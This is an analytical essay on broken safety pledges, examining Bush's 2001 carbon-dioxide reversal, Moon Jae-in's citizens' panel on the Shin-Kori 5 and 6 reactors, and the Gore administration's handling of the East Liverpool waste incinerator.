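Climate change had not been prominent in the campaign, and opponents of the pledge became alarmed when the new administration seemed ready to honour it. On February 26, 2001, five weeks after the inauguration, Christine Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, made clear on television that the administration favoured regulating carbon dioxide. A newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that took industry money and campaigned against the pledge, reported her remarks.

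The Center for Public Integrity reports that executives from coal, utility and railroad companies went to Washington in late February to warn that the limit would "kill coal". Newsweek reported that Thomas Kuhn, the head of the main electric utility lobby and a former roommate of Bush's at Yale, had telephoned senior White House aides. Kuhn replied that the industry did not need him to call anyone to make its opinions heard. His reply is close to Lindblom's idea of structural power, though his job was to lobby.

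On March 1, Haley Barbour sent Vice President Dick Cheney a memo titled "Bush-Cheney Energy Policy & CO2". Barbour, a former chairman of the Republican Party, had helped plan Bush's campaign and now lobbied for Southern Company, one of the country's largest coal-burning utilities. He asked in the memo "whether environmental policy still prevails over energy policy with Bush-Cheney", as he thought it had under Bill Clinton and Al Gore. He copied several cabinet members and senior aides, but not Whitman or the treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, who had warned the cabinet about global warming. The public learned of the memo months later and saw the full text only after a lawsuit.

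The decision does not seem to have been final at that point. On March 2, The Washington Post quoted a White House official who was confident that Bush could risk disappointing some industry leaders over carbon dioxide.

On March 6, four Republican senators, Chuck Hagel, Jesse Helms, Larry Craig and Pat Roberts, wrote to ask Bush where he stood. CorpWatch, a group critical of corporate power, reported that they were worried about the economic effects of a limit. Whitman argued the other way in a memo to Bush the same day. CBS News' *Whitman's Plea To Dubya* (2001) quotes her as calling global warming "a credibility issue for the U.S. in the international community" and urging him to keep treating it as real and serious.

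Bush answered the senators on March 13, less than eight weeks after taking office. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he still promised to seek mandatory cuts in sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury, but he reversed his position on carbon dioxide and opposed requiring any cuts. The detailed plan he presented in February 2002 proposed caps on only the other three pollutants, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Seeks to Curb Power Plant Emissions, Sets Climate Goals*. Congress never passed the plan.

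### Energy prices, California and the Senate

The reasons Bush gave for changing his mind concerned energy supply and prices, not the interests of coal companies. AIP's *Global Climate Change* (2001) quotes him telling reporters on March 29 that "circumstances have changed since the campaign" and that the country was in an energy crisis. California had already run short of electricity, and coal produced more than half of the country's supply. In the letter, Bush also relied on a new study by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. The study found that capping carbon dioxide along with the other pollutants would push utilities further from coal to natural gas and make electricity significantly more expensive.

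This defence is serious because the study came out in December 2000, after the speech, and the shortages were real. Even without pressure from coal lobbyists, a president might still have hesitated to raise electricity prices that year.

But the defence doesn't explain why he had to abandon the limit altogether. In the same letter, he proposed to phase in cuts in the other three pollutants "over a reasonable period of time", and he could have offered the same for carbon dioxide. At the press conference, he objected that a cap would need a great deal of natural gas to flow immediately, but he had promised cuts within a reasonable period, so power companies would not have had to switch fuels by the summer.

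The study was also less neutral than it looked. The Center for Public Integrity found that David McIntosh, a congressman allied with the coal industry, had requested it and set terms that excluded some cheaper ways of meeting the target, such as trading emissions with other countries. The agency had warned that including them would probably lower the cost. It was already known that limits on carbon dioxide would favour gas over coal, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas had promoted gas for that reason in 1988.

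The business-pressure view has a difficulty here too, because Bush's fear of high electricity prices has two possible explanations. Someone who follows Lindblom could count it as structural power, since Bush depended on private companies to supply electricity. But voters dislike high bills for their own reasons, and a president who worries about prices may simply be responding to voters. If every concern about prices counts as business power, no evidence could count against the theory.

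Opposition in the Senate is a weaker explanation. Bush cited a 95–0 vote, but in that vote senators opposed an international treaty like the Kyoto Protocol, not limits on American power plants. Two days after his letter, members of both parties introduced bills in the House and the Senate to cut carbon dioxide from power plants, as The Village Voice's *Lawmakers Call for New Pollution Limits* (2001) reported. Their sponsors included the Republican senators Jim Jeffords and Susan Collins. Neither bill became law, and Congress might well have blocked the pledge if Bush had pursued it, but he gave it up before Congress could do so.

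### How much the memos prove

The documents show the order of events and who argued for what. Their dates are the best evidence that lobbying mattered. On March 2, a White House official still thought that Bush could defy the industry, but by March 13 Bush had given in. The December study had not changed in that time, and California had already been short of power for months, but pressure from companies, conservative groups and senators had grown since late February.

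These documents do not prove that Barbour changed Bush's mind. In his letter, Bush argued, as Barbour had in his memo, that addressing the energy shortage should come before limiting carbon dioxide, but two people worried about the same shortage would probably make the same argument. In the passage that the Center for Public Integrity quotes, Barbour appealed to the administration's wish to differ from its predecessor and did not threaten to withhold donations or close plants. Whitman's memo shows that Bush had heard the case for keeping his word, but not why he rejected it.

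Opponents of the pledge quickly claimed credit. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute told supporters that they had won "a famous victory" and that the December study had given the administration "the cover they needed". Jack Kemp, a former vice-presidential candidate who was then a fellow of the institute, also praised it for providing political cover, though he joked that many others were trying to take the credit. People who raise money for a cause have reason to exaggerate their influence. Politicians also mainly need cover for things they already want to do, so these claims are at least as consistent with a president who wanted to drop the pledge as with one whom lobbyists forced to drop it.

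Critics of Bush's reversal on carbon dioxide were also sure of its cause, but no better able to prove it. Grist reported that a member of the National Coal Council, which advises the government, had resigned over the reversal and blamed it on coal lobbying. ABC News' *Bush Reverses Course on Carbon Dioxide* (2001) also pointed to the coal industry, while The Village Voice blamed the oil industry.

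Lobbying probably determined when Bush reversed himself, and it may well have caused the reversal, with the energy crisis making the change easier to defend. Only a record of what Bush, Cheney and their aides said to one another between March 6 and March 13 could settle the question.

Businesses were also on both sides. Enron and other gas interests lost, even though Lay was a personal friend of the president, so money and access can't be the whole explanation. Coal companies and the utilities that burned coal stood to lose the value of mines and plants they already owned, whereas Enron hoped to profit from a market that did not yet exist. Firms usually fight harder to protect what they have, and the government depended on coal plants for half the country's electricity. If these are the reasons coal won, the promises most likely to be broken are those that threaten plants already running.

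## The view that reversals follow from legal limits and new information

Politicians who abandon a safety promise usually say that the law left them no choice or that keeping the promise would have been a mistake, and they often say both. They rarely admit that an industry talked them out of it. When George W. Bush dropped his promise to limit carbon dioxide, he told reporters that circumstances had changed.

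Defenders of a government that broke a promise may claim that it could not keep the promise or that it should not have kept it. To support the first claim, they have to identify a law, court ruling or contract that stood in the way. The second requires an argument that the policy would have left the public worse off, and it can be true even if the government had every power it needed to keep the promise.

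Even if legal limits or new information give a government an excellent reason to break a pledge, the pledge still counts as unfulfilled. But the reason affects how far voters should trust the government's next promise.

### Legal limits on keeping a promise

Voters generally cannot enforce an election promise in court. In *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), Stokes describes a British case in which a mother sued Tony Blair's government for phasing out her daughter's private-school scholarship, although Labour had pledged to protect the scholarships of current pupils. The judge ruled that "pre-election pledges are irrelevant" in law and that the education secretary could change policy, but scolded ministers for having to explain away their own statements.

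Agencies can usually withdraw a company's permit only on grounds that the law lists, such as a breach of its conditions or new evidence of danger, and they have to let the company respond first. A change of government is not normally one of those grounds. The owner can sue if the government closes a plant unlawfully, while residents who relied on a candidate's word can't sue when the plant opens. However, a hazardous plant often needs several permits over its life. A new government may be able to refuse the next one, tighten the conditions or ask the legislature to change the law.

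Compensation claims can make a promise expensive to keep. The United States constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, many investment treaties give foreign companies similar protection, and Germany ended up paying power companies over its nuclear exit. But a government that can keep its promise by paying compensation is not legally blocked. Ministers who say compensation stopped them chose, perhaps sensibly, to spend the money on something else.

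Legislatures often leave decisions about individual plants to regulators, so that politicians can't use permits to reward friends or punish enemies. In 1993, in a dispute over logging in Oregon, a US federal appeals court held that the ban on private contacts with officials deciding a formal case applies even to the president and White House staff. A president who had promised to stop a plant could therefore break the law by privately calling the officials deciding its permit in a formal case. He could still appoint the head of the agency and propose stricter general rules.

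Sometimes the law forbids politicians to treat a promise as binding. In 1981, Britain's highest court struck down a cut in London's public transport fares that Labour had promised before it won control of the city's council. Several of the judges said councillors had been wrong to regard their manifesto as binding, because they also had a duty to local taxpayers. A minister who must decide a planning case on the evidence has a similar problem if a campaign promise makes the decision look already made.

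An outgoing government can also make things harder for its successor by granting permits, signing contracts or issuing rules in its last weeks, which is an issue in the dispute over the Ohio incinerator's permit. Undoing inherited decisions takes time. In 1983, the US Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of an earlier rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not given adequate reasons. An agency can repeal such a rule, but it first has to gather evidence and explain its decision properly.

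Most of these limits make a promise slower or more expensive to keep, but few make it impossible. Politicians can also learn about most of them before making promises.

### Whether politicians should always do what they promised

The best-known defence of politicians who act independently of their voters comes from Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Burke thought that Parliament existed to deliberate, and that members could hardly do so if voters in distant towns had already decided for them. On this view, a representative is a trustee who uses his own judgment to act for other people's benefit.

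But Burke was objecting to instructions from voters. A politician who volunteers a promise has already exercised his judgment, so Burke's argument justifies breaking it only if he has learned something since. Stokes also objects that Burke and other eighteenth-century sceptics believed politicians judge better than their constituents, which is hard to reconcile with wanting those constituents to choose the politicians.

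In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), the French political theorist Bernard Manin explained why election promises aren't legally binding. The founders of modern representative government knew of systems in which voters gave delegates binding instructions, but rejected them. They left representatives free to depart from their promises, and voters could dismiss them at the next election. Manin's account doesn't show that politicians are morally free to ignore their promises.

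In "Rethinking Representation" (2003), the American political scientist Jane Mansbridge drew a distinction that is more useful for judging reversals. In the traditional model, which she called promissory representation, politicians make promises at one election and voters judge at the next whether they kept them. In anticipatory representation, politicians try to do what voters will approve of at the next election. Voters may have changed their minds by then, partly because the politicians have explained the problem to them. A reversal that breaks a promise made at the last election may therefore win voters' approval at the next. Mansbridge recognised the danger that politicians might manipulate voters while claiming to educate them.

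Stokes tested this defence by studying Latin American presidents elected between 1982 and 1996, many of whom campaigned against market reforms and then carried them out. Alberto Fujimori of Peru campaigned against sudden price rises, then imposed the largest price adjustment in recent memory ten days after he took office. Carlos Menem of Argentina hinted that he would stop paying the foreign debt, then sent a former opponent who had favoured full repayment to negotiate it.

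Stokes argues that some such presidents may have been serving voters, though another explanation is that they were serving themselves or their friends. In the model in *Mandates and Democracy*, politicians care about both voters' welfare and holding office, and voters are unsure which policies work. A candidate who thinks an unpopular policy is best for voters may conceal it during the campaign, adopt it after winning, and hope the results will change voters' minds before the next election.

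How voters later judged governments that switched policy gives some evidence of which explanation is right. In *Neoliberalism Without Mandates*, another chapter of the book, Stokes reasons that if voters come to support such a government, this is some reason to think the switch was in their interest. Voters in Venezuela and the Dominican Republic punished the parties of presidents who had switched. But *Mandates and Democracy* records that two of the presidents who had campaigned hardest against market reform were among the continent's most popular politicians by the end of their first terms. Both changed their constitutions so that they could run again, and won.

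This evidence is weaker than it seems. Fujimori had already carried out a coup against his own congress when he was re-elected, so the vote was not a clean test of his economic policy. *The Other Side of Neoliberalism*, a later study of the region, points out that governments can also avoid defeat by compensating people hurt by reform shortly before an election. Stokes also sees harm in broken promises, because a government that misleads voters about their choices may leave them less able to choose well next time.

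Safety promises fit the argument less well than economic ones. Voters can see within a few years whether inflation has fallen. But if a government lets a dangerous plant open and nothing goes wrong before the next election, voters learn very little about a risk of perhaps one serious accident in a thousand years. A politician who breaks a safety promise for the public's good therefore needs evidence other than re-election to show it.

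### Moon's promise on Shin-Kori 5 and 6

South Korea's president Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two large reactors under construction near Busan. He gave up that promise after he asked a random sample of citizens to study the question and most of them thought he should finish the reactors.

The nuclear regulator had approved construction in June 2016. During the 2017 presidential campaign, Moon promised to cancel the project in agreements with anti-nuclear groups, in interviews and in his policy booklet, according to *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (Joo, Lee and Park, 2019), a Hanyang University study of South Korea's use of public deliberation. This was a pledge in the strict sense, since anyone could later check whether construction had stopped for good.

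Moon won on May 9 and took office the next day. On June 19, he announced that he would seek a "social consensus" on the two reactors and abide by it. He noted that the project was already 28.8 percent complete and that stopping it would affect the local economy, and he listed other considerations, including compensation and electricity supply. Nuclear Engineering International put the money already spent at 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion).

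The cabinet agreed on June 27 to suspend construction of the reactors while an independent commission organised the deliberation. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company building them, then stopped work for three months. It expected the pause to cost about $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, 2017).

### How the citizens' panel worked

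The commission first surveyed 20,006 people by telephone. Accounts differ on how many were available for the panel. Joo and colleagues give 5,047, including people who were unsure about taking part, while 5,981 expressed interest according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The commission drew 500 of these people at random, balancing the sample by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of those selected, 478 attended an orientation day on September 16, and 471 completed the process.

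Panel members received a 70-page sourcebook at the end of September. The commission wrote the background chapters, and each side wrote a chapter of arguments. Each side's chapter came first in half the copies. Members could also watch 11 online lectures and ask experts questions.

They then spent October 13 to 15 together in Cheonan. In successive sessions they considered the general case for and against the reactors, safety and the environment, electricity supply and costs, and their final conclusions. Speakers from both sides gave presentations, and groups of nine or ten discussed them and then questioned the experts.

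The panel members took the work seriously. Joo and colleagues report that 66 percent read the whole sourcebook and that 68.5 percent correctly answered at least six of eight factual questions in the final survey. Members had less chance to argue with one another. One critic cited in the study calculated that each member had an average of under two minutes to speak in the group discussions of particular issues, and the groups spent much of their time choosing questions for the experts.

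Both sides complained about the information. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, said its opponents had corrected only two of the 19 passages it objected to in their chapter, and had added its comments to five. Anti-nuclear groups objected that the commission let researchers from state-funded institutes argue for construction. They also thought the contest was unequal because conservative politicians, the conservative press and the nuclear industry campaigned so heavily against them. A conflict mediator whom Joo and colleagues interviewed also called it unequal, because the reactors were already under construction and so much money had been spent that the economic case for finishing them was more persuasive.

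The mediator's objection is only partly fair. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to finish a reactor. But more than a quarter of the work was done, so the country could get two complete reactors by paying only for the rest. A sensible panel had to take that into account. Its answer therefore applies to finishing these two reactors and might have been different if construction had not begun.

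### How opinion moved

The official result was 59.5 percent for finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent for stopping them. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, give the actual count as 275 to 196, or 58.4 percent for finishing. They don't explain the difference, but the commission based its estimates on how it had drawn the sample, so it probably weighted the answers.

Most of the late movement came from undecided members. In *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori*, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) found that about 130 members were undecided before the three days in Cheonan and only about 13 afterwards. They also found that the undecided had moved towards finishing the reactors. The head of the commission said that support rose in every age group during the process, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties. Fewer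 opponents seem to have changed their minds, since only 29 percent of members in the final survey sympathised at all with the arguments against their own position.

The panel did not reject Moon's wider policy. In the same survey, 53.2 percent wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5 percent to keep it at the current level and 9.7 percent to expand it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that members cared most about safety but chose to finish the reactors already under construction because they doubted that other energy sources could replace nuclear power straight away.

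Kim and Yim question how stable the answers were. More members than expected mentioned compensation or protection for people living near reactors when asked what the government should do next. The materials had barely covered this, but an anti-nuclear speaker had discussed it at length just before the final survey. If a last speech could change those answers, it might also have changed some votes. But that speaker wanted to cancel the reactors, so her speech is unlikely to explain why the panel chose to finish them.

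This kind of deliberation also does not always favour nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean panel with one the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly during the Japanese panel.

Moon accepted the recommendation two days after he received it. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* (2017) reports that he asked those who had supported his pledge to accept it too. His government kept its plan to start no new reactors, although later governments did not. Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of South Koreans wanted new reactors to go ahead as planned. This suggests that most voters did not object in the long run to finishing Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but it can't show whether the reactors are safe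 enough.

### A test for the excuse that "our hands were tied"

A government that blames the law can take credit for a popular promise and avoid blame for breaking it. Few voters can judge whether a permit was really irrevocable, and the government often keeps its legal advice secret. A government can also create the constraint itself, for example by ordering a review when it already has a good idea of the result. Joo and colleagues note that critics of South Korea's deliberation panels accuse governments of using them this way.

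Three questions help to separate a real obstacle from an excuse:

- Was the obstacle knowable when the politician made the promise?
- Did the government use the powers it had?
- Did it publish its reasons in a form that others could check?

If a politician could have known about the obstacle during the campaign, making the promise was careless or insincere, even if breaking it later was the right decision. A government's claim that it could not act is weaker if it had powers it didn't use. Bush, for instance, could point to a study that came out after his speech, but he never tried phasing in the limit on carbon dioxide. Published reasons matter most when a government says it has learned something new, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it did or just changed its mind.

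Moon does badly on the first question. The regulator had issued the permit eleven months before the election, and construction was visibly under way. It was also predictable that cancelling the project would lead to job losses and financial costs. His one real excuse is that he won an early election after his predecessor's impeachment and had no transition period in which officials could brief him. That might explain why he didn't know the exact cost of compensation, but not why he wouldn't have known that the reactors were already being built.

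Moon had considerable power to keep the promise. KHNP belonged to the state and had indicated in May that it would have to follow government policy. It stopped work in July, although opposition members of parliament called its decision illegal. The Supreme Court later rejected a challenge to the permit by Greenpeace and local residents (Baek, *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval*), so the permit would have survived without government action. But Moon did not have to wait for the courts, and he scrapped plans for six other reactors on which construction had not begun.

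He also had less drastic options. Jang Jae-yeon, a critic whom Joo and colleagues quote, argued that the government could have finished the new reactors and closed older ones early to compensate. According to the groups that wanted to cancel the reactors, the government stayed neutral during the deliberation and the ruling party stopped arguing for its own pledge. Moon therefore can't claim he was unable to stop the project. The better defence is that he should not have stopped it, which the panel's vote supports. The vote carries more weight because he had promised in advance to follow it and because the result was, according to Nuclear Engineering International, unexpected.

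The record on publishing reasons is good for the panel but poor for the president. The commission released its survey results, the sourcebook and the minutes of its meetings. The government also allowed a separate committee to check the commission's work, which is how outsiders know about the faults in it. The committee found that people who volunteered for the panel differed in income and politics from those who did not, and it recommended treating the panel's result as advice to the government, not as the decision itself.

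There is no comparable record of why Moon replaced a firm promise with a panel. Joo and colleagues found that the government had not disclosed who proposed the panel or what advice ministers received between the election and the June 19 speech. They suspect that the cost of cancelling the project was a major factor. Without the undisclosed information, nobody can rule out that the nuclear industry lobbied for the change.

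## Why the promise on the Ohio waste incinerator was not kept

The hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, began limited commercial operation in April 1993. Four months earlier, Al Gore had said that it must not do so until serious questions about its safety were answered. Gore, by then vice president, blamed the law and a last-minute decision by the outgoing president, George H. W. Bush. Opponents of the plant suspected that a rich backer of Bill Clinton's campaign was responsible. In 2000, Bush's former head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) testified that Gore had changed his mind.

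### The plant and its permits

Four companies formed a partnership called Waste Technologies Industries (WTI) in 1981 to build the incinerator. They chose East Liverpool partly because it was near the steel mills and chemical plants that would supply the waste. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1994), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described a $165 million plant in a floodplain on the bank of the Ohio River, about 300 feet from some homes and 1,100 feet from a school. It could burn about 60,000 tons of waste a year, such as solvents, oils and paint residues.

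The town was poor, and many people welcomed the plant. Alonzo Spencer, later one of its leading opponents, told Salon that he had supported it at first because it would bring jobs and tax revenue. Construction employed more than 500 workers, and by May 1994 the plant had 156 permanent employees. Opponents feared an accident so close to a school. They also worried about lead and mercury, which burning can't destroy, and about dioxins, highly toxic chemicals that can form when waste containing chlorine burns.

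Long before Gore took up the issue, EPA and the state of Ohio had issued WTI's permits in 1983 and 1984. According to Salon, Ohio passed a law a few months later requiring new incinerators to be at least 2,000 feet from any home, but exempted WTI. Ohio's supreme court upheld the state permit in 1986. The partners built the incinerator between 1990 and 1992, and in November 1992 a federal judge refused West Virginia's request to stop them from running it.

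### What Gore said in July and December

In a speech in Weirton, West Virginia, on July 19, 1992, Gore called the idea of the plant "just unbelievable". Multinational Monitor's *Burning Promises*, an April 1993 editorial against the incinerator, quotes him as saying it was "deserving of a full-scale investigation". The editorial also reports that Clinton told an environmental group in December 1991 that he supported a moratorium on building new hazardous-waste incinerators. Neither Gore's remarks nor Clinton's committed them to stopping a plant that was already finished. The Los Angeles Times later reported that both candidates had said during the campaign that they would not let the plant open until it was proved safe, but the July quotations are vaguer.

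Gore was much more specific on December 7, a month after the election. He promised to withhold the test burn permit until all the legal questions were answered, and said that serious safety questions "must be answered before the plant may begin operation", according to Salon. That day, Gore, six other senators and a House member asked GAO to examine the plant's permit and its effects on health and the environment.

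Three months earlier, GAO had reviewed part of the project in *Ohio Hazardous Waste Incinerator* (1992) and found that EPA had followed federal rules when it approved a change to the permit without considering the plant's location. Gore therefore had some warning that a new inquiry might not find the permit unlawful.

His December statement covered both the test burn, which the Bush administration decided on, and the start of operation, which the Clinton administration decided on.

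### The test burn and the permission to operate

In a test burn, a company burns selected wastes under several sets of operating conditions while technicians measure what comes out of the stack. EPA uses the results to set the plant's final operating limits. Down To Earth reported that WTI already had permission to burn hazardous waste for 720 hours before the test, so the company could have burned some waste even if Gore had been able to block the test.

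WTI wanted to start quickly. It claimed that the idle plant was costing it $115,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). On January 8, 1993, twelve days before Clinton's inauguration, EPA approved the company's plan for the test burn. William Reilly, the agency's head under Bush, was still in charge. Gore had only said what the new administration would do, so this approval by the old one did not literally break his promise about the test burn.

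But Reilly's agency had left its successors another decision. A company could normally move straight from a test burn to limited commercial operation. Under the plan EPA approved, WTI instead had to stop feeding in hazardous waste after the test until it could certify that it met the limits on soot particles and carbon monoxide.

WTI carried out the test in March. It met those two limits, but GAO's report lists three other problems:

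| Substance | Result in March 1993 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent | Plant missed the required 99.99% destruction in two of nine runs | WTI passed a repeat test in February 1994 |
| Mercury | Emissions about 4.5 times the permitted level | EPA cut the amount of mercury that WTI could feed in |
| Dioxins | Emissions 2.8 times the level EPA had expected | WTI improved its carbon injection system, and average emissions fell by 90% |

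WTI told EPA about the carbon tetrachloride failure on April 2. EPA approved commercial operation on April 6, according to Salon, which also reports that the public did not learn of the failed test until April 12. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Approves Toxic Waste Incinerator* says the agency reported that the test burns had met the emission levels in the permit. That was misleading at best, since EPA already knew about one failure. It did not yet know about the mercury, which WTI reported on April 26, or about the dioxins.

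The partial failure did not require EPA to keep the plant closed. The agency's rules said it could let an incinerator run under the conditions in which it had passed, and on April 12 it barred WTI from operating under the conditions in which it had failed. But the failure gave the new administration a good reason to wait for GAO, if it still wanted one.

Gore's own administration broke his promise in April 1993, when it approved the plant without waiting for GAO's review or EPA's assessment of the health risks. GAO did most of its work between March and December 1993 and reported in September 1994, 17 months after the plant opened for business. EPA finished its assessment in 1997.

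### What the courts decided

Greenpeace and 12 residents of East Liverpool sued WTI in January 1993, arguing that dioxins from the plant would endanger public health. In March, a federal district judge agreed and barred the plant from operating after its test burn. This was what Gore had said should happen, but officials from the EPA and the Justice Department had testified for WTI at the trial, according to Salon.

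An appeals court suspended the order later that month. Multinational Monitor reports that the next day Clinton announced he would not oppose commercial operation. In November the appeals court dismissed the case. According to ELR's summary, *Greenpeace v. Waste Technologies Indus* (1993), the court ruled that federal hazardous-waste law did not let a district court hear a citizens' suit to stop a plant with a valid permit from opening.

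Other challenges failed for similar reasons. In March 1993, a different appeals court dismissed West Virginia's case because opponents of a permit had to challenge it directly in an appeals court within 90 days of EPA's decision. In January 1995, a third court held that it had no jurisdiction over EPA's decision to let the plant run after the test burn, according to ELR's *Greenpeace v. EPA* (1995).

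The judges ruled that the residents and West Virginia could not bring these cases in these courts. Because they did not decide whether the plant was safe or whether EPA could have closed it, the rulings do not support Gore's position that nothing could be done.

### The claim that Gore's hands were tied

Gore's spokeswoman, Marla Romash, said in early 1993, "We know the problem's there, but our hands are tied." Gore used the same phrase on Pittsburgh television in March 2000. According to Grist's summary, the administration said it had discovered late that it could not legally block the plant, because approval had come in Bush's last weeks in office.

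GAO agreed with EPA that the federal permit was valid. It found several mistakes in how EPA had handled the application, but concluded that none required EPA to terminate the permit. For example, EPA had not obtained the landowner's signature or required an engineering analysis of whether the plant could withstand a flood. EPA officials also believed that they could not have revoked the plant's state air permit, because a court had ruled in a 1986 Detroit case that the agency could not revoke such a permit if it had failed to object in time.

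Terminating the federal permit would also have been slow. EPA would have had to announce its intention, invite public comments and allow an appeal to its Environmental Appeals Board. WTI would probably have gone to court as well.

But GAO also found that "the grounds for terminating WTI's permit or imposing a penalty were present". In 1990, the partnership had broken a condition of the permit by giving one of its members, Von Roll (Ohio), control over running the plant without notifying EPA in advance. In August 1993, EPA added Von Roll (Ohio) to the permit and sought a penalty of about $65,000. GAO considered this a lawful use of the agency's discretion, which also allowed EPA to terminate the permit, with or without a penalty, or to do neither.

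Shutting a $165 million plant over late paperwork would admittedly have been harsh. Von Roll's parent company had been in the partnership from the start, and EPA considered the change technical. Ohio's attorney general concluded in June 1993 that later changes of ownership had violated state law, but EPA thought the law on this was unclear. A court might well have seen termination on such grounds as a pretext.

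However, Gore had promised answers before the plant operated, not termination of the permit. To keep that promise, EPA needed only to delay its April approval. WTI could have argued that it was entitled to start once it met the limits on particles and carbon monoxide, and EPA could have replied that the plant had just failed another standard. The administration never tried to delay the approval, so nobody knows who would have won.

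The reasons officials later gave suggest that the government did have the power to act. In a 2000 letter to Terri Swearingen, a nurse who helped lead the opposition, EPA accepted that it could still start proceedings to terminate the federal permit, but said that WTI's violations had not been serious enough to justify this. AlterNet's *The Town That Hates Al Gore* (2000) quotes a spokeswoman, Maria Meier, who said that after a review the White House "eventually sided with the plant", which suggests it had a choice.

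### Jackson Stephens and the pressure of jobs

Many of the plant's opponents thought the administration had sided with WTI because of Jackson Stephens's ties to Clinton. Stephens ran Stephens Inc., an investment bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, that owned one of the four original partners in WTI. Hugh Kaufman, a whistle-blower at EPA, said of WTI that "all money roads lead to Jack Stephens". Cohen and Solomon (1993) wrote in a newspaper column, *Gore is Green. . .Like the Color of Money*, that Stephens was a major backer of Clinton's campaign who had raised $100,000 for him in 1992, and that a bank partly owned by Stephens's family had given the campaign a $3.5 million line of credit.

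GAO's report confirms the original stake but says that Von Roll's American company bought it in May 1990, more than two years before the election. Salon reports that Stephens remained liable for the investment after the sale. This is plausible because, according to GAO's account of the partnership agreement, an original partner that passed its share to a sister company stayed liable for that company's obligations. So Stephens may still have stood to lose money if the plant stayed shut. Cohen and Solomon suggest that his reputation was also at risk.

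The money and the old stake are reasonably well established. But none of these accounts cites a letter, a telephone call or a witness to support the allegation that Stephens used his influence to save the plant. By contrast, the evidence in the dispute over George W. Bush's promise on carbon dioxide includes at least a dated memo from a lobbyist to the vice president.

The timing also gives the allegation little support. Stephens had given his support by the time of the election, and that didn't stop Gore from threatening to hold up the plant in December. Someone could have asked for a favour in return after that, but this is a guess. Stephens had also given $100,000 of his own money to the Republicans in 1988, so his support for Clinton may have had nothing to do with the incinerator.

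Cohen and Solomon found another possible conflict of interest in Robert Sussman, EPA's deputy administrator and a law-school classmate of the Clintons. He had represented the chemical industry's trade association while two of its largest members were negotiating to supply most of WTI's waste. His role was more important than a deputy's usually is because Carol Browner, the new head of EPA, had stepped aside from the case over her own links to opponents of the plant. But his former job shows only that he might have been sympathetic to WTI, and Salon reports that Browner left the matter to career officials.

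Even if the government did Stephens no favour, business could also have influenced the decision through its structural power, because the government wanted jobs and investment. Down To Earth reported that the plant's supporters promised hundreds of jobs and $2.3 million a year in taxes, and that residents who wanted those jobs demonstrated outside Greenpeace's offices. WTI's spokeswoman accused Gore of going back on the campaign's promise of economic revival. Cohen and Solomon wrote that by March Gore was talking about the government's obligations to the plant's investors.

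A Senate aide who supported Gore told Salon that Gore had made the promise "without strategy" and that there was "too much money and power on the other side". The aide also said that the administration had few of its own appointees in place and that career officials at the EPA defended the previous administration's decisions. Rick Hind of Greenpeace thought the White House had sacrificed East Liverpool because it was afraid of looking too green. These explanations are more believable than a favour to one backer, but they come from an anonymous source and an opponent of the incinerator, so they are far from proof.

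The administration's policy on other incinerators is consistent with this explanation. In May 1993, EPA announced a draft strategy to reduce hazardous waste and tighten the controls on burning it. News reports that spring also described an 18-month freeze on new hazardous-waste incinerators, a partial version of the moratorium Clinton had supported. Cohen and Solomon complained that the freeze was full of loopholes and that by November EPA had not revoked or denied a single permit because of it. Even if EPA had applied the freeze strictly, it would not have hurt WTI, whose incinerator was already built, and it might even have helped the company by limiting competition.

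### Reilly's testimony

The most damaging evidence against Gore came from Reilly. Shortly before the 2000 election, when Gore was the Democratic candidate for president, the Los Angeles Times reported testimony that Reilly had given to Robert Martin, the EPA ombudsman investigating the plant. Reilly described a meeting in his office in January 1993 with Kathleen McGinty, then Gore's chief environmental adviser. He said she told him that Gore "had had second thoughts about his position", had decided not to interfere in the regulatory process, and would be grateful "if I [Reilly] simply made that decision before leaving office".

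McGinty also testified under oath that she did not recall meeting Reilly about the incinerator, but that she respected him and would not contradict him. She said she did not recall anyone ever asking for her side's opinion on whether the plant should go ahead. She was firmer when the story became public, saying that "despite what Reilly says" the transition team had never suggested what the outgoing administration should decide. She called the timing "very suspicious". Gore's spokesman, Jim Kennedy, said the team had taken care not to influence pending decisions because doing so would have been highly inappropriate.

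Reilly had reasons to slant his account. He had served in a Republican administration, and Gore had spent years blaming it for a decision Reilly's agency had made. He was also recalling a conversation from more than seven years earlier. Ohio Citizen Action, the environmental group that released the transcript, wanted the plant shut.

McGinty's objection about timing is weaker than it sounds, though, because Reilly's story was not new. Swearingen had told Salon months earlier that Reilly had described such a conversation to her. Her version, as Salon retold it, put the conversation after Clinton took office, which can't be right because Reilly's agency had already approved the test by then. But her account shows that Reilly did not invent the story in the last days of the campaign. McGinty, the only other person known to have been there, declined under oath to say that he was wrong.

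Gore's supposed reason was also respectable. A politician who has asked for an investigation might well learn during the transition that White House officials should keep out of individual permit decisions. But if that was Gore's reason, he should have said so in public. If Reilly's account is accurate, Gore's side asked for the decision that Gore later said had left him unable to act.

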